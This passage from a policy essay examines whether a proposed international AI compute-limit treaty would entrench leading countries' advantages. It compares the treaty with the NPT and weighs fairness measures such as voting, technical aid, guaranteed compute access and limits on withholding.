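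The rule could also make the leaders' advantage permanent. OpenAI used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as MIRI's limit would allow for a new model. The draft allows existing AI to stay in use, so American companies could keep models that a Brazilian company would not be allowed to match. Testing by the technical body would not give other parties access to these models unless the owners agreed. If AI added one percentage point a year to members' economic growth and an excluded country missed all of it, that country would be about 10% poorer after ten years than if it had kept pace.

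Poorer countries have good reason to be suspicious, because the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament and all of them still have nuclear weapons more than 50 years later. China has already objected to Pax Silica. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, although the US State Department had said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country.

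Supporters of exclusion can reply that an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no say in causing it. A few companies and governments now make decisions that endanger everyone, and an unequal agreement might be better for poor countries than no agreement. This is a strong argument for limiting those companies and governments, but a weaker one for denying ordinary AI services to countries that could not cause a catastrophe.

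Drafters could reduce the unfairness in several ways:

- **Votes.** If Anyone Builds It gives every party a vote in an annual conference that elects the ten regional members of the council. A single party can also block an amendment to the main treaty. But the five permanent members of the Security Council would keep their seats without election, and the largest suppliers could still threaten to leave if they lost a vote.
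- **Technical aid.** The coalition could pay for inspectors and train regulators, so that poor countries would not fail an audit for lack of staff. This would help them comply with the rules but give them no say in what the rules were.
- **Guaranteed access.** A treaty could promise each member a minimum amount of computing power and allow its withdrawal only for named violations. The government that hosts the data centre could still cut it off, as Washington did with Anthropic's models. Spreading the data centres across several countries would reduce this risk.
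- **Limits on what members may withhold.** The coalition could promise never to withhold medical services or safety tools, and never to use exclusion in unrelated disputes. Each such promise would protect ordinary people but leave it with less to bargain with.

None of these measures would remove the lead that some countries had when the agreement began. Drafters could require those countries to share access to their best existing models or stop using them, but sharing might spread dangerous capabilities, and the countries would strongly resist giving the models up. It is also unclear who should decide when AI is safe enough to lift the limits. The leading countries know the most about the technology, but they would also have the most to gain from making that decision themselves.
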